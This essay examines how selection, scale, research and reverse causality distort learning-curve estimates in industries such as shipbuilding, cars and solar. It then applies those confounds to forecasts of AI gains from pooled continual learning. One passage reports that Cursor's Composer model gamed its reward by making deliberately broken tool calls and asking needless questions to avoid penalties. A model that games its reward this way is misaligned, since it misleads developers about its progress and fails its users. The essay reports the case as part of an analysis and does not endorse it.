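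Kavlak and colleagues make this argument themselves. They credit market-expanding policies with all the cost reductions from economies of scale and learning by doing, and with half of those from research, because private firms funded about half of the research. By this count, the policies account for roughly 60 per cent of the fall in cost between 1980 and 2012. Nemet, whose own breakdown had attributed little of the fall to learning, told MIT News that growing demand was the most important driver of the cost reductions over the previous 15 years. He said that policies in Japan, Germany, Spain, California and China had "created opportunities for automation, scale, and learning by doing".

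A rough calculation shows how much the choice matters. If the whole curve has a learning rate of 20 per cent, its exponent is 0.32, and each share of the fall in cost gives a smaller exponent. (The shares refer to dollars rather than percentages, so the results are only approximate.)

| What extra demand is assumed to cause | Share of the fall in cost | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 20% |
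| Scale, factory learning and half the research | 60% | 12.5% |
| Scale and factory learning | 29% | 6% |
| Factory learning only | 7% | 1.5% |

For a decision about subsidies, the second row is a better starting point than the first or the last, but it probably overstates their effect. It assumes that a dollar of private research cuts costs as much as a dollar of public research. It also counts all market growth as a result of policy, although some buyers would have wanted panels anyway and others bought them because prices had fallen for unrelated reasons. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that up to 23 per cent of the fall in module costs came from developments outside the solar industry.

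Public research also improved solar modules and made them cheaper before there was much of a market. *The impact of policy on technology innovation and cost reduction*, a working paper from Imperial College London, describes a project that the US Jet Propulsion Laboratory began in the mid-1970s. The project cut the cost of producing modules to less than a fifth of what it had been and led to designs much like today's. Support for installing panels came later and helped manufacturers build larger, more automated plants.

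If plant scale and research account for most of the fall in costs, a government might get more for its money by funding them directly. Nemet's 2007 paper raises the possibility of relying less on "riding down the learning curve" and more on incentives for specific cost-cutting investments. Pillai recommends supporting the producers of silicon and factory equipment as well as the module makers. Neither study compares what the two approaches would have cost.

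Even a modest learning rate can greatly increase a subsidy's effect on sales, because cheaper products attract more buyers. In Barwick and colleagues' simulations, subsidies without learning raised cumulative sales of electric cars by 30 per cent. Subsidies and learning together raised them by 170 per cent compared with neither, which is 60 per cent more than the sum of their separate effects. The simulations use the estimated learning rate throughout, so if that rate reflects research or other outside progress, they overstate what the subsidies achieved through experience.

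## Selection: surviving firms and successful technologies

When high-cost firms close, an industry's average cost falls, which can look just like a learning curve. The shift of solar production towards low-cost Chinese firms is an example of this selection.

### Five firms that never improve

Suppose five firms make identical pumps at unit costs of $6, $8, $10, $12 and $14, and these costs never change. Customers buy 100 pumps a year, split equally among the firms still open. The $14 firm closes after the first year and the $12 firm after the second.

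| End of year | Firms open that year | Cumulative output | Average cost per pump that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 100 | $10 |
| 2 | 4 | 200 | $9 |
| 4 | 3 | 400 | $8 |
| 8 | 3 | 800 | $8 |

On logarithmic axes the first three points lie almost exactly on a straight line, with an exponent of 0.16 and a learning rate of just over 10 per cent. That line predicts a cost of $7.16 at a cumulative output of 800, but the average stays at $8 because the closures have stopped. Even if more firms closed, the average could not fall below the best firm's cost of $6.

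This can happen even if no firm closes. If all five firms stay open but the lowest-cost firm makes 60 of the 100 sales and the others make ten each, the average cost is also $8. *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, a US Census Bureau working paper, refers to considerable evidence that industries become more productive as better businesses displace worse ones. It adds that researchers usually lack data on each producer's prices, so a firm that can charge more may look more efficient than it is.

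### Firms that find out how good they are

Jovanovic (1982), in *Selection and the Evolution of Industry*, offers a reason why inefficient firms open at all. In his model a founder does not know how efficient the new firm will be and has to run it to find out. In simplified form,

cost this year = the firm's lasting cost + luck

Suppose pumps sell for $10 and luck typically raises or lowers a firm's cost per pump by about $2 in any year. A founder whose pumps cost $12 in the first year may have a good firm that had a bad year. If the average is still $12 after four years, bad luck is less likely to be the reason, because the average effect of luck over four years is typically only about $1. She closes the firm, while a founder who keeps seeing costs of $8 expands. Jovanovic calls this "noisy selection" and proposed it to explain why small firms grow faster than large ones but fail more often.

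These firms learn what their costs are, not how to lower them, yet the model produces much of what an analyst would expect from learning by doing. Old firms have lower costs than new ones because most of the inefficient firms of their age have closed. They have also produced more because efficient firms expand, which is another case of reverse causality. Even a comparison of firms in a single year therefore shows cost falling with cumulative output.

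Klepper and Thompson (2003), in *Submarkets and the Evolution of Market Structure*, give another possible explanation for the link between age and survival. In their model, every firm has the same chance of entering each new part of a market, or submarket, and closes only when all its submarkets have disappeared. A laser maker, for example, might sell to surgeons, printers and surveyors. Older firms tend to be in more submarkets, so they survive better, although no firm is more capable than another and none improves. A finding that old firms rarely fail is therefore weak evidence of learning or of differences in quality.

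### Old shipyards

Older and larger American iron and steel shipyards were more likely to survive, as older and larger producers are in most industries. The yards might have learned as they aged, or the survivors might have been better from the start. Thompson (2005), in *Selection and Firm Survival*, tested both explanations with records on individual plants from 1825 to 1914.

An invented example illustrates the second possibility. Of 100 new yards, half are strong, with a constant 5 per cent risk of closing each year, and half are weak, with a constant 30 per cent risk.

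| Age of yards | Strong yards open | Weak yards open | Share expected to close in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 17.5% |
| 5 | 39 | 8 | 9.5% |
| 10 | 30 | 1 | 6.1% |

The risk of closing falls by almost two thirds in ten years, but only because nearly all the weak yards have closed. An analyst who could tell strong yards from weak ones would find that age has no effect on that risk within either group.

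Thompson used a shipbuilder's experience before it entered the industry as a stand-in for its quality. Once he controlled for this experience, the effects of age and size on survival disappeared. He concluded that older shipbuilders were more likely to survive mainly because of selection.

Experience from before entry might itself be a form of learning, as when a firm built wooden ships before it turned to iron. But such a head start should matter less as newcomers catch up. If one yard enters with experience worth 50 ships and another with none, both build at the same pace, and the experience exponent is 0.3, the experienced yard's first ship costs 69 per cent less than its rival's. When each has built 500 ships, the gap is 3 per cent. Thompson found that the effect of earlier experience on survival was large and extremely persistent, which fits a lasting difference in quality better than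 a head start.

His study is about closures, though, and a yard's survival depends on its costs relative to its rivals' costs. If all the yards had learned from one another equally fast, their costs could have fallen a long way without making old yards less likely to close than young ones. The result is good evidence against learning that gave older yards an advantage, but it does not show how much of any fall in shipbuilding costs came from selection.

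### What car makers brought with them

The number of American car producers peaked at 272 in 1909 and fell to nine by 1941. Klepper (2001), in *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital*, traced the origins of all 725 firms that entered between 1895 and 1966. The table shows differences in the annual risk of exit, calculated from the coefficients in his first equation, which also controls for each firm's age, period of entry and location.

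| Background | Entrants | Risk of exit compared with inexperienced firms |
|---|---|---|
| Existing business from another industry | 120 | 34% lower, or 56% lower if it had made carriages, bicycles or engines |
| New firm whose founder had headed another business | 108 | 39% lower, or 52% lower if that business made carriages, bicycles or engines |
| New firm whose founder came from a car maker (a spin-off) | 145 | 43% lower |
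| None of these | 352 | – |

The equation assumes that a firm's background has the same proportional effect at every age, so it cannot show whether the advantage lasted. Klepper's survival curves are better evidence, and they show that the gap between experienced and inexperienced firms persisted, as it did in shipbuilding.

The coefficients imply that the annual risk of exit rose by about 6 per cent with each year of age for firms that entered after 1909, but fell by about 3 per cent a year for those that entered by 1904. By age 15, the early entrants' risk was 76 per cent below that of the late entrants.

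Klepper doubts that learning by doing explains this lasting advantage, because he would expect the benefit to shrink as all firms grew. He attributes the advantage mainly to research, whose cost a large firm can spread over more cars. His argument against learning is not conclusive, because in a learning curve the cost gap between two firms depends on the ratio of their cumulative outputs and closes only if the smaller firm grows faster in percentage terms. Ford and General Motors instead raised their joint share of output from 38 per cent in 1911 to over 60 per cent in the 1920s.

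The spin-offs also show why it is hard to separate a firm's quality from its learning. Spin-offs had about 60 per cent less risk of exit if their founder came from a firm that was, or had recently been, the industry's largest producer, after allowing for how long that parent firm lasted. Klepper suggests that Olds and Ford, the first to mass-produce cars, gave their employees unusual challenges to learn from. An analyst who counts only a spin-off's own output would see a firm that was good from the start, even though its founder had learned by making cars for someone else.

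Klepper also found signs that founders had some idea of their ability before they entered, contrary to Jovanovic's assumption. Among entrants up to 1904, inexperienced firms outnumbered spin-offs 112 to 16. Among entrants after 1909, when competition was tougher, the count was 91 to 82. If weak founders increasingly stay out, average cost can fall because better firms enter, as well as because firms close.

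*Entrant Experience and Plant Exit* reports that experience from before entry also affected plant closures in seven regional manufacturing industries in the United States. But such experience is not always a good measure of lasting quality. Bayus and Agarwal (2007) found that firms diversifying from other industries at first survived better than start-ups, but that the reverse was true among later entrants.

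### Following the same firms

The obvious remedy is to follow each firm over time instead of using industry averages. In the pump industry, costs stay flat at the $6, $8 and $10 firms, so an analyst who follows each firm finds, correctly, no learning.

Economists usually do this with fixed effects, which give each firm its own constant in the regression:

log(cost of firm i) = a_i − b × log(cumulative output of firm i) + luck

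The constant a_i absorbs any lasting cost differences between firms, such as those from a better site or a more talented founder. The estimate of b then depends only on how each firm's cost changes as its own output accumulates.

Firm fixed effects do not remove the bias that arises when luck affects which firms survive. Suppose many firms have an underlying unit cost of $10, but luck makes it $9 or $11 in any one year. In the first year the price is $12, so every firm stays and the average cost is $10. In the second year the price drops to $10, and the firms with a cost of $11 close before reporting their figures. The survivors report $9, compared with an average of $10 for the same firms a year earlier. If they made equal amounts in both years, their cumulative output doubled as their cost fell, so the estimated learning rate is 10 per cent even though no firm has improved. If the failing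 firms do report their final year, their highest costs coincide with their highest cumulative output, which lowers the estimate.

Firms can also differ in how fast they improve. Suppose two firms start with a cost of $10, and one cuts its cost by 20 per cent with each doubling of cumulative output while the other cuts it by 5 per cent. After three doublings, their costs are $5.12 and $8.57. If the price is then $8, the slower firm closes, and an analyst who studies only the survivor will report a learning rate of 20 per cent. That rate is correct for the survivor but too high for a founder who does not yet know how fast her firm will improve. Keeping the closed firm's records in the data helps only partly, because a firm that lasted three doublings provides far fewer observations than one that lasted ten.

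A third method is to model exit directly, by estimating each firm's chance of staying open and using it to adjust the cost equation. This works best when the estimate includes a variable that affects closure but not production cost. Land value could be one, since a shipyard on valuable city land may close and sell its site while an equally efficient yard on a remote river stays open. Thompson's and Klepper's measures of earlier experience would not work, because experience probably affects cost as well.

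Owners may also know more than the analyst and close their firms for reasons that never appear in the data. *A Structural Empirical Model of Firm Growth, Learning, and Survival* finds that entrepreneurs observe the lasting part of their profit without error and are much better informed than the public. No adjustment can recover what a closed firm's costs would have been ten years later, so the analyst has to assume that similar surviving firms are a fair guide. That assumption is doubtful if the closed firm would have improved more slowly.

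Studies of a single plant avoid these problems because no firms drop out of the data, but researchers still choose which plant to study. An economist would have been much less likely to study a steelworks with equipment as old as Horndal's but flat productivity.

### Selection that hides learning

In most of these examples, selection makes the estimated curve too steep, but it can also make the curve too shallow, especially when an analyst compares old firms with new ones. Suppose firms come in four kinds, with initial unit costs of $8, $10, $12 and $14, and experience eventually takes $3 off each. At today's price of $10, only the two lowest-cost kinds of new firm can stay open, and their average cost is $9. Older firms of the same four kinds started when prices were higher, and their costs are now $5, $7, $9 and $11. Only the last kind has to close, which leaves an average of $7. Experience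 lowered every older firm's cost by $3, but the comparison shows a difference of only $2, because experience lets the firms that started at $12 stay open, and they raise the older group's average.

The firms that leave an industry do not always have the highest costs. About 6 per cent of Klepper's car makers left through a merger or a purchase by another car maker. If a rival bought the pump firm with the $6 cost and shut it down, the industry's average cost would rise from $10 to $11. A high-cost firm with loyal customers may stay open for years.

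Competition can also remove the fastest learners before they have learned much. Geroski and Mazzucato, in *Myopic selection*, modelled two firms, one of which starts with higher costs but would end with much lower ones if it kept producing. Harsher competition makes this firm less likely to survive, but more competitive in the long run if it does. Data from such an industry might therefore contain no steep learning curves or one very steep one, depending on whether the firm survived its expensive early years.

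### Technologies that left few records

Collections of cost curves face the same problem. To fit a curve, a researcher needs years of cost and output figures, as Nagy and colleagues had for their technologies. A product that stayed expensive probably sold little, so statisticians had less reason to track it.

Suppose five new technologies start at $100 a unit and compete with an established product that costs $50. Investors pay for five doublings of output, then abandon any technology that still costs more than $50.

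| Learning rate | Cost after five doublings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | Abandoned |
| 5% | $77 | Abandoned |
| 10% | $59 | Abandoned |
| 15% | $44 | Succeeds |
| 20% | $33 | Succeeds |

A researcher who later collects long records finds only the two technologies that succeeded, whose learning rates average 17.5 per cent. The average for all five was 10 per cent. A forecast for a sixth technology based on the two successes would put its cost at $38 after five doublings of cumulative output, low enough to beat the established product. At the average rate for all five, it would cost $59, which is too much to compete.

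The bias is smaller if technologies succeed for reasons other than fast learning. A technology that starts at $45 can compete without any learning, so it could add a flat curve to the collection. Governments also keep some expensive technologies going, as the United States did with solar modules in the 1970s. But firms may direct research towards products that already sell well, as the specialty-chemicals company did. That would make those products' curves even steeper.

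Thompson's and Klepper's results cannot show how large this bias is, because they concern the closure of firms and not the slope of cost curves. *Do Pioneers Really Have Long-Term Advantages?* (Golder and Tellis, 1992) is a better model. It studied the rewards of being first into a market, and controlled for survival bias by including pioneers that had failed as well as those that had succeeded. For technologies, a researcher could start from an old list, such as every project that an energy ministry funded in a given year, and reconstruct the costs of them all. The abandoned projects would have short records, but their early slopes would show whether they had been improving more slowly than the successes. Without such a comparison, a forecaster who averages learning rates from long cost records has no sound basis for deciding how far to reduce that average for a technology that has not yet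 succeeded.

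## What the confounds mean for forecasts of AI learning

AI systems that improve by pooling the experience of many copies have no long cost record, so forecasters who apply a learning curve to them have to take its exponent from another industry. The approach is attractive because AI could accumulate experience quickly. A steelworks that has run at a steady rate for ten years needs another ten to double its cumulative output. An AI company can run thousands of copies of one model at once, limited mainly by its supply of chips.

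### The case for pooled learning

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, lose what they have picked up when a session ends. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, described this problem in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). After he had rewritten several of a model's paragraphs, it could start to give him good editing suggestions, but the next session began from nothing. He considers this lack of continual learning, meaning improvement on the job after the original training, a major reason why such models cannot replace most office workers. Once companies solve the problem, he expects copies of a model to work throughout the economy and merge what they learn. One AI would then in effect be "learning how to do every single job in the world", and it might become superintelligent quite rapidly without any further improvement in algorithms.

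Six months later, Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, described AI agents that do jobs and bring their lessons back to a shared "hive mind" model, but he now expected diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal and the next thousand less, and he doubted that the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed. He guessed that the gains might follow a power law in the number of copies deployed. A reader who replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast site thought that work such as AI research has so many rare cases that even a billionth copy would meet something new. In learning-curve terms, they disagree about the exponent, and neither estimates it.

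Nobody appears to have fitted a learning curve to pooled AI learning, partly because companies have hardly begun to pool what their AIs learn. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's 2026 piece *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel distinguishes updating a customer's own copy of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, from merging many customers' versions back into the main model. He says merging may be harder, but he expects companies to manage it. People in the industry also disagree about when continual learning of any kind will work well. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever shares Patel's view that it is a major obstacle, while Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has sounded more hopeful.

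### A thousandfold increase in experience

A learning curve turns growth in experience into a forecast with one line of arithmetic:

gain in productivity = (growth in cumulative output)^(exponent)

Suppose that pooling raises an AI system's cumulative output a thousandfold. Thompson's exponent for the Liberty shipyards, estimated without capital in the equation, is 0.493, which gives a gain of about 30-fold. Adding capital lowers the exponent by two fifths, to 0.291, and the forecast gain by three quarters, to 7.5-fold. Halving an exponent reduces the gain to its square root, so half of 0.493 would give a gain of only 5.5-fold.

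The next table repeats the calculation with other corrected estimates. It treats a fall in cost per unit and a rise in output per worker as the same kind of gain.

| Estimate | Exponent | Gain from 1,000 times the output | Gain from 1,000,000 times the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships, capital left out | 0.493 | 30 | 908 |
| Liberty ships, capital included | 0.291 | 7.5 | 56 |
| Wartime labour hours, with a time trend | 0.217 | 4.5 | 20 |
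| Electric-car batteries, with all controls | 0.112 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| Boeing B-17, with record output included | 0.05 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

The last four rows correct for different things, so the spread between them is not a margin of error. The Boeing figure, for example, excludes whatever managers learned by pushing production to new records, which Mishina considered the main form of learning at the plant.

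All these gains are also far outside the range of the data. The Liberty yard with the longest run built 351 ships. A thousand times as many would be 351,000, or 130 times what the whole programme delivered. Nobody knows whether the line would have stayed straight that far. At the four largest yards, hours per ship had already risen from their lowest point by the end.

Deciding which output counts is also difficult. If a thousand copies do the same job, the job's cumulative output may well grow a thousandfold. If they do a thousand different jobs and nothing carries over, each job draws on only one copy's experience, and pooling it across copies adds nothing. Patel himself stresses how much of most jobs depends on the particular company. At the car plant that Levitt and colleagues studied, a third model started with many more defects despite all the cars the plant had already built.

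Partial transfer falls between these cases. Barwick and colleagues estimated that a battery made by another firm added 4.4 per cent as much to a supplier's experience as one of its own. If copies of an AI learned from each other at that rate, a thousand of them would give each job 45 times the experience of one copy. At an exponent of 0.291, the gain would be a factor of 3, instead of 7.5 with full transfer. Unlike rival battery makers, copies of one model can share weights, so their rate could be much higher. But the rate has to be measured, and a forecast that multiplies by the number of copies assumes that it is 100 per cent.

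### What else improves as AI use grows

Each of the confounds in the factory studies has a counterpart in AI, and some of them are unusually large.

Training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model, confounds estimates of AI learning as cranes did for the shipyards. Google's capital spending, which includes more than AI, was $31 billion in 2022 and was expected to be about $190 billion in 2026, according to its chief executive, Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*. Its newest training chip has nearly three times the raw computing power of the previous generation. The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap* (2026) reports that Pichai also told investors that the next generation of leading models needs "much larger base models". If a larger model appears after a year of heavy use and does better than the old one, a regression on cumulative use alone will attribute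 to use the improvement that came from compute.

Serving a model to more people at once also lowers the cost per person, even if nobody has learned anything. A chip works efficiently only when it handles many requests together. Patel roughly estimates that DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, needs more than 2,400 simultaneous requests to make full use of the hardware, and that running a private copy for one person might take over 100 times as much computing for the same work. This economy of scale matters most for small providers and for customers with their own versions of a model, since a company with a billion users passed the threshold long ago.

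Better hardware and engineering also lower costs. The Decoder's *Google CEO says Pichai says people "love" AI Overviews* (2026) reports that the cost of producing Google's AI search answers had dropped by 30 per cent, which the company credited to hardware and engineering. In the same quarter, Google's CEO, Sundar Pichai, complained of a shortage of computing capacity. Such a shortage could keep prices up while models improve, as the polysilicon shortage did with solar panels.

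Prices are a poor guide to any of these costs because profit margins change. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) for o1, a model that works through problems step by step. In early 2025, DeepSeek began selling a competing model for $0.55 per million. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, takes the gap as evidence that the higher price reflected market power. He also finds that prices started to fall faster in May 2024, when competition intensified. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* finds that prices for models with open licences fell much less than the lowest prices overall. Many companies can host an open model, so its price probably includes less profit, and the slower decline in open-model prices may be closer to the true decline in cost.

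Research can make a model cheaper before anyone uses it. In a "mixture of experts" model, only some of the parameters are used for each token. DeepSeek's version uses 37 billion of its 671 billion, which Du says cuts the computing per token 18-fold. He attributes slightly more than 100% of the fall in cost to a productivity residual and almost none to graphics chips, and concludes that software and design were responsible. But a residual contains everything the equation leaves out. In a calculation based on prices, that includes shrinking margins and any learning from use.

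Selection arises when companies withdraw old models and launch new ones. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measured this effect using 21,024 posted prices and a scale of model quality estimated from benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the prices of individual models, tracked from month to month, fell by only about 7 per cent a year, however much people used them. The price of a given level of quality fell by about 40 per cent a year, entirely because the models on sale became more capable.

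In the invented pump industry, following the same firms over time correctly removed the false learning. Following the same AI model over time could remove real learning as well, because a company may train its next model on conversations with the last one, and that experience would lower the price only when the next model was released. Zhu's finding rules out large price cuts during a model's life, but it doesn't explain why the next model was better.

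Finally, people switch to better models, so good performance causes heavy use. Patel predicts that continual learning will help the leading company pull further ahead, because the best model will attract the most work and the most feedback. But the best model would attract the most work even if feedback did not improve it. Google has already claimed to have such a loop. Pichai said that its developers went from half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 to over three trillion in May, and that this scale helped to improve its Gemini 3.5 model. But developers would also have used the model more because it had improved.

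### A learning curve for tokens

With figures for prices and use, anyone can draw a learning curve for AI. Pichai gives the number of tokens that Google processed each month as 9.7 trillion in May 2024, roughly 480 trillion in May 2025 and over 3,200 trillion in May 2026. If use grew at a steady percentage rate between those dates, the total for a year is

12 × (last month − first month) / log(last month / first month)

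This gives about 1,450 trillion tokens for the first year and 17,200 trillion for the second. Use before the first year was about 30 trillion, if it had been growing as fast as it did in the following year. Cumulative use was therefore about 1,480 trillion tokens in May 2025 and 18,700 trillion in May 2026. It grew 12.7-fold, which is an increase of 2.54 in its natural logarithm.

Zhu's price at constant quality falls by 0.51 a year in logarithms, so

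naive exponent = 0.51 / 2.54 = 0.20

That exponent implies a learning rate of 13 per cent, which would look ordinary among manufacturing industries. Nordhaus got the same exponent for a hypothetical industry with no learning.

The same thing could have happened here. Suppose every AI company deletes its users' conversations unread. Researchers find better designs, chips improve and rivals cut their margins, so the price of a token of given quality falls 40 per cent a year. Customers use far more tokens because new models can do more. The figures above and the exponent of 0.20 stay the same, but experience has no effect. As in Nordhaus's model, many other mixtures of experience and outside causes fit the figures equally well.

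The result also depends heavily on which price the analyst uses. The next table divides four measures by the same growth in use. The figure for a fixed benchmark score comes from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which, according to Zhu, estimates a five- to tenfold fall per year. The paper's data start before Google's second year, so the last two rows are only rough.

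| Measure of price | Change per year | Naive exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Individual models, followed over time (Zhu) | 7% fall | 0.03 |
| Token at constant quality (Zhu) | 40% fall | 0.20 |
| Fixed benchmark score (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5- to 10-fold fall | 0.63 to 0.91 |
| Running the most advanced models on benchmarks (Gundlach and colleagues) | 3- to 18-fold rise | −0.43 to −1.14 |

The last row has the opposite sign because a better answer may take many more tokens. *The Price of Progress* gives an example in which the price per token falls tenfold but slightly better performance takes a hundred times as many tokens, so the best result becomes ten times as expensive. Zhu could not establish that the quality-adjusted price of a completed task had fallen. Employers pay for finished tasks, so the curve for tokens may be a poor guide to what AI labour will cost.

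The estimate also depends on the dates chosen. Zhu's index covers 18 months, and extending Google's growth to the same period lowers the exponent from 0.20 to 0.18. But the index did not fall between January and July 2026, while cumulative use, again assuming steady growth, nearly tripled. An analyst with data from only those months would find no learning, even though demand was still growing. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that the traffic developers send to Google's models rose by 40 per cent in three months, to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute.

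Even the estimate of 0.20 is imprecise. Zhu's margin of error alone allows values from 0.04 to 0.35, and the calculation compares one company's usage with list prices across the whole market. Better data would narrow the range but would not separate the effect of experience from the other causes.

### Training the same model with and without its users

A company could avoid most of these problems by training one version of a model on its users' conversations and leaving another version unchanged. Several groups have done something close to this.

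*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trained a model on users' follow-up messages in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A reply such as "no, I meant the other file" carries information about the previous answer, so nobody had to rate the answers. The paper reports that the model became better at following instructions on standard benchmarks and got no worse at other things. This is fairly direct evidence that one model can learn from many people's conversations, because the benchmarks test it on tasks those people did not set.

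*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also found clear gains from training on conversations, but measured them for individual users, using each person's long-term history. Some of the improvement may come from knowing a particular person's preferences, which would not help a copy working for somebody else. The researchers used a fixed set of conversations. They believed a model that kept learning from its own users would gain much more, but left that for later work.

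Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has tried this on live customers. Its Tab feature suggests the next edit while a programmer types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, who work on it, trained the model on whether people accepted its suggestions, with a new version every hour and a half to two hours. The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If the second figure is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the model had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion. That is useful to a programmer, but it is different from learning to write better code.

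Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks, and produced a new version every five hours. Training drew on billions of tokens from real use. According to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, users kept the model's edits 2.28 per cent more often, sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and waited 10.3 per cent less time. According to the same summary, the model sometimes improved its score without improving its work, by making deliberately broken requests to its tools to escape a penalty and by asking needless questions to put off risky edits. Cursor had to correct for this, much as Thompson had to allow for Liberty ships that yards built quickly and badly.

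These tests make it hard to claim that AI systems learn nothing from use. But each compares a model with and without the training, and a single comparison isn't enough to estimate an exponent. To estimate one, a company would have to train identical models on different amounts of experience and test them all on the same new tasks. If the error rate were 10 per cent after a million conversations, 8 per cent after ten million and 6.4 per cent after a hundred million, the exponent would be about 0.10, and a thousandfold increase in conversations would roughly halve the error rate.

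Models that train on more conversations also use more compute, so such an experiment should also give the comparison models an equal amount of training on other material. To measure the value of pooling, the company would also have to compare a model trained on every customer's conversations with models that each trained on one customer's. Companies such as Cursor seem to have most of the data they would need.

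### A rough range or no number at all

Until someone runs that experiment, a forecaster might use the corrected estimates from industry. Shipyards, bomber plants and battery factories have little in common, yet their corrected exponents in the earlier table all lie between 0.05 and 0.3. With exponents in that range, a thousandfold increase in experience multiplies productivity by somewhere between 1.4 and 7.5. This range is wide but still useful to a planner, because it excludes both no gain and a 30-fold gain. Patel's guess of a power law also has the right mathematical form.

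The objection is that the range describes people learning to make one product, and AI differs in ways that affect the curve. Some supposed differences matter less than they seem to. The forum post *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* suggests that AI may need over 2,500 times as much experience as a person to learn the same skill. If that handicap is constant, it shifts the whole curve without changing its slope, so a thousandfold increase in experience still brings the same proportional gain. The handicap would still greatly affect how well the AI performs at the start.

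A more serious difference is that copies of an AI model work in parallel. The crew on a yard's hundredth ship could draw on the previous 99, but a thousand copies that start the same task at once can't use each other's results. Because the copies are nearly identical, many of them will also make the same mistake. Together they will learn less than one copy that did the task a thousand times and learned after each attempt. Frequent updates reduce the problem, but even Cursor's copies work for five hours between versions.

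Other differences could make the industrial exponents too low. Copies do not retire or enlist in the army, and a company can give a new copy everything the old ones know. In a reply to Patel's first essay, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that a human brain does perhaps 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime. He expects large training runs to reach 10^27 soon, enough for about 3,000 lifetimes. He argues that an AI that learned as much as a person from the same amount of computing would become vastly superhuman almost at once. Since this has not happened, he infers that AI will either learn less from each experience or need far more computing to learn as much. In the second case, the supply of chips would limit the gain, however many copies were at work.

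Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* likewise expects AI researchers to outnumber human researchers and think faster, but generalise less well. It concludes that data shortages would slow progress without stopping it, perhaps making each step take 50 per cent longer. That figure is illustrative and does not come from a fitted curve.

The curves also measure a different kind of gain from the one that mostly concerns Patel. A shipyard with an exponent of 0.291 builds the same ship with less labour as it gains experience. Patel mostly asks whether an AI can learn jobs it cannot yet do, and an experience exponent has no obvious meaning for a job with no successful output. For a task AI already does, such as sorting invoices, cost per correctly sorted invoice would be a fair equivalent of hours per ship.

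The objection is right that 1.4 to 7.5 is not a range within which the true gain probably lies, since the errors could go in either direction and the industries behind it are mostly ones whose products succeeded. The corrected curves are more useful for checking someone else's forecast than for making one. For a thousandfold increase in pooled experience to make AI 30 times as productive, the exponent would have to be about 0.49, well above all the corrected estimates in the table. Anyone who forecasts that gain should be able to point to something about AI learning that explains the higher exponent, because the size of the uncorrected industrial curves is not enough to justify it.
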